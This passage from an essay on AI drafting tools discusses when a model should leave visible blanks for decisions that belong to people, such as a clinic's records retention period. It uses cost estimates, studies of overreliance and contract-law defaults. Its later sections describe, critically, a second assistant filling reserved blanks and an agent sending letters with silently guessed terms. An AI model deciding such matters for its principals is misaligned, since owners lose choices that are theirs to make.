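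Offering alternatives helps most when people don't realize how much choice they have. A manager who sees "five" and "ten" side by side learns that the law does not fix the number. Each option should come with its main consequence, or the manager may pick the one in the middle.

### Deciding before seeing the draft

Another approach is to have reviewers write down their own answer before they see the model's. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) builds this into a tool for evaluating documents such as research papers. Reviewers must complete their own evaluation before the tool displays it beside the AI's and highlights the differences. Zhang, Lu and Zhu demonstrated the tool on one paper but did not measure whether evaluating first led to better judgments.

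In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimates from tissue images before seeing an AI recommendation. Deciding first left them some independence, but not much, since their final answers gave only slightly more weight to their own estimate than to the AI's. Time pressure appeared to increase the AI's influence.

A randomized trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, found no advantage in having clinicians form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, compared with 82% for those who saw it afterward and 75% for those without AI. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant overall, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better on final diagnoses and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so following it more closely was probably a good strategy. This doesn't apply to a retention period,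 because the owners decide what it should be and the model has no better information about their choice than they do.

Asking people to think about a draft's assumptions after they have seen it may not be enough. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan before giving feedback. Another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed, a third did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

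The assumptions group accepted faulty drafts least often, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that this exercise reduced overreliance most effectively. But the difference was significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, not with the control group, and the control comparison is the one that matters when deciding whether to add the exercise. After the team adjusted for individual and task differences, the assumptions group even had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group. The experiment therefore only weakly supports making people name assumptions.

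When a decision is still open, asking the medical director to choose a number before she reads the draft has much the same effect as leaving a gap for her to fill. This is useful when someone else wrote the draft and left no gaps, as with a vendor's contract. But somebody first has to list the open decisions, and will probably miss the ones nobody thought of.

### Decisions that a correct guess doesn't make

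As *p* approaches zero, so does the cost of a silent fill in the formula. A model that always guessed correctly would never need to leave a gap. This is reasonable for a date format but not for a reserved decision, and the argument has four steps:

1. Some choices belong to a particular person or body because of their authority or duty. A city council sets fees, and a physician approves the destruction of medical records.
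2. To exercise that authority or fulfill that duty, the person has to make the choice or knowingly leave it to somebody else.
3. A correct guess predicts what the person would choose, but the person still hasn't chosen it.
4. A draft that contains the correct guess therefore leaves the decision unmade. If the draft also hides the choice, the person is less likely to make it.

The first step is the least controversial, although people may disagree about which decisions belong on the list. The second lets owners delegate, for example by telling the manager to use whatever period is standard. But a physician may have a duty to judge each case personally rather than delegate that judgment to a manager or a model.

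People are most likely to reject the third step, because if the owners would have chosen ten years anyway, the clinic keeps the same records for the same time, and it is hard to say who has lost anything. But an official who has made a choice can explain it and knows when to reconsider it. In Kingsland, the water superintendent could not explain a fee in the city's own rules. People also change their minds while they deliberate, so there may be no fixed preference for the model to predict. And even if a model forecast a council's votes perfectly, the council would still have to vote to pass a law.

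One could try to add this to the formula by letting *A* be what it is worth to the clinic to have its owners make the choice themselves. Suppose the model's guess is always right, but there is only a 30% chance that the owners notice there is a choice. The silent fill costs 0.7*A*. The gap costs $80 plus 0.01*A*, so it is better whenever *A* is more than about $116. Improving the model's accuracy doesn't change this, because the cost of the silent fill comes from owners not noticing the choice.

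This works for owners who merely prefer to decide for themselves, but it is less suitable for duties. A clinic can't skip a physician's approval just because getting it costs more than $116.

*AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study of tools that help researchers disclose their use of AI, similarly recommends that software automate tasks such as phrasing and formatting, but help people make judgments rather than implicitly decide for them. It cites Horvitz in support, but Horvitz's rule is more permissive because it let LookOut act without asking whenever its confidence was high enough. That made sense for LookOut because the user owned the calendar and could change the appointment.

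### Is approval afterward enough?

A natural objection is that the person responsible will approve the document anyway. Managers routinely sign letters that assistants wrote, and nobody says the assistants made the decisions. If the medical director reads and signs the retention policy, she has accepted everything in it.

This is right if she knew there was a choice, but not if she thought the law required ten years. Similarly, under US agency law, someone who approves an unauthorized act afterward generally isn't bound by that approval if they didn't know the material facts.

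Contract law is stricter, and people are usually bound by what they sign even if they haven't read it. That settles who bears the loss, but it doesn't mean the signer considered the term. An experienced lawyer approving a two-page agreement can reasonably be expected to know that every term is negotiable, but a clinic manager with a thirty-page contract needs the draft to point out the choices.

The right person also has to approve the draft. Even if a physician reads it carefully, her signature doesn't settle a question that is the owners' to decide, unless they have given her that authority.

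### Default rules that make people reveal what they want

If a contract doesn't cover something, the law supplies a default rule. Many defaults are the terms that most parties would have chosen, which saves them from writing everything down. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that the law should sometimes use a *penalty default* instead. This is a term that at least one side would not want, which gives that side a reason to negotiate a different one.

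Under US sales law, for example, a court can supply a reasonable price if the parties leave it out, but it generally won't enforce the deal if they leave out the quantity. Ayres and Gertner explain that the parties can easily write down a quantity beforehand, while a court would struggle to work it out later. They also interpret the foreseeability rule in *Hadley v. Baxendale* this way, since under that rule a mill that would lose unusually large profits from a late delivery has a reason to tell the carrier in advance.

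A visible gap has a similar effect. A policy with a blank before "years" isn't ready to use, so the manager has a reason to find out what the owners want. Silently filling in the usual market term is more like applying a default based on what most people would choose. But a legal default applies because the contract doesn't mention the subject, and a lawyer can look it up. The filled-in term appears in the contract as the parties' own words, so a court will probably treat it as their choice.

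Legal scholars disagree about penalty defaults. FSU Law Review's *Volume 33, Number 3* contains a critique by the economist Eric Maskin, who examines whether there is a theoretical case for them, and a reply by Ayres, who maintains that they exist and should. Ayres also responds to Eric Posner's claim that contract law has none. The dispute matters less for drafts than for courts. The law has to impose its default even on people who may never have heard of it, such as a mill owner who ships something once, whereas everyone who reads a draft can see a blank, and leaving it unanswered usually only causes a delay.

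Schwartz and Scott (2016) raise a problem that applies more directly to AI. They argue that outsiders who write default rules lack the local knowledge to fill gaps well. A language model trained on thousands of policies can describe what clinics usually do, but its training data won't show that this clinic's storage room is full or that a former patient is threatening to sue.

Parties also sometimes leave a matter open on purpose because they can't agree yet and want to go ahead with the rest. Neither a typical term nor a penalty default suits them, since both would settle the question. The draft should record that they left it open, for example with "the parties will agree on the amount by June 1". An AI assistant that completed the clause would override their decision.

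### An urgent clinical note

In an emergency, completing a gap may cost far more than $30. If a physician has to answer a question before the software releases an order, the delay can hurt the patient, as happened when a compulsory drug alert held up treatment. Under the formula, a silent fill is the better choice when *c* is large enough.

But work can continue while a gap remains. If a patient is unconscious and the team doesn't know their allergies, the note can say "Allergies: not known". That takes no longer to write than "No known allergies", and the next physician can allow for the uncertainty when choosing a drug. Even unfilled, the gap is useful because it accurately records what the team knows. Guessing would be especially dangerous here, since hurried clinicians are probably less likely to catch a wrong entry.

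The software should therefore let a physician sign an urgent note with gaps in it, but it should keep the gaps visible and bring them up again when there is time. It should stop the physician only if going ahead without the answer is more dangerous than waiting.

### A user with no expertise

Gaps work badly when the reader can't fill them. Suppose the manager can't reach the owners or a lawyer, so there is a 50% chance that the manager fills the gap carelessly, and a careless entry is wrong half the time. The gap then costs $30 + 0.5 × 0.5 × $5,000, or $1,280. The model's silent guess costs at most $1,000, even if nobody catches a mistake. A flagged guess with a short explanation would be better than either if it led the manager to catch some of the errors.

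Beginners still need to know about the choices, because they are the least likely to ask. Two participants in *Vibe Visualizing* got opposite trends from ChatGPT because it had averaged each year's values in one session and summed them in the other. Neither calculation is necessarily wrong, but a beginner who saw only one chart would not have known that another was possible.

The kind of knowledge that is missing also matters. Somebody writing a will may not know how many witnesses the state requires, and the model should look that up. But only they can decide who should get the house. A draft for a beginner should therefore leave fewer gaps about technical matters and keep the ones about the person's own wishes.

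### A second AI that fills the blanks

A manager who receives a draft with three blanks may paste it into another assistant and ask it to finish the document. The second model then replaces "[owners to decide]" with "ten", so leaving the blank achieved nothing. This may be worse than if the first model had filled the blank without saying so, because an owner who remembers the blank will assume that somebody answered it. There appear to be no published measurements of how often this happens.

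A blank that names the person who must decide gives the second model a reason to leave it alone, but a model instructed to finish the document may still fill it in. Storing the decision separately from the text would be more reliable. The clinic's software could record the chosen retention period, who chose it and the date, and mark the policy as unfinished until an owner completes that record. A model could still propose a number but could not approve it.

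The second model should fill the blank when the decision has already been made. For example, if it has the minutes of a meeting where the owners chose seven years, it only has to copy the number and cite the minutes.

### An agent that sends documents itself

If an AI agent sends a letter without anyone reading it first, the chance of catching a wrong fill before it goes out is zero. With the retention policy's numbers, a silent fill would cost $1,000 on average. Leaving a gap doesn't help, because the recipient would get a letter with a blank in it. The agent has to ask first, hold the letter, or leave out the sentence that depends on the open decision.

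Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call an action "terminal" if it ends the conversation and the user can't correct it. Developers can't rely on more reasoning to make an agent ask questions before such an action. When the team gave a standard agent based on GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason, it asked very few questions and seemed to use the extra reasoning to write a better answer.

Agents can also repeat the same guess many times. Suppose the clinic's agent sends 500 payment reminders and gives them all a 14-day deadline. There is a 5% chance that the owners would object, and correcting each letter would cost $20. The expected loss is only $1 per letter, so a $30 question seems wasteful if the agent considers one letter at a time. But the expected loss for the whole batch is $500, and one answer covers every letter. The agent should add up the expected losses from all the documents that depend on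 a choice before it decides whether to ask.
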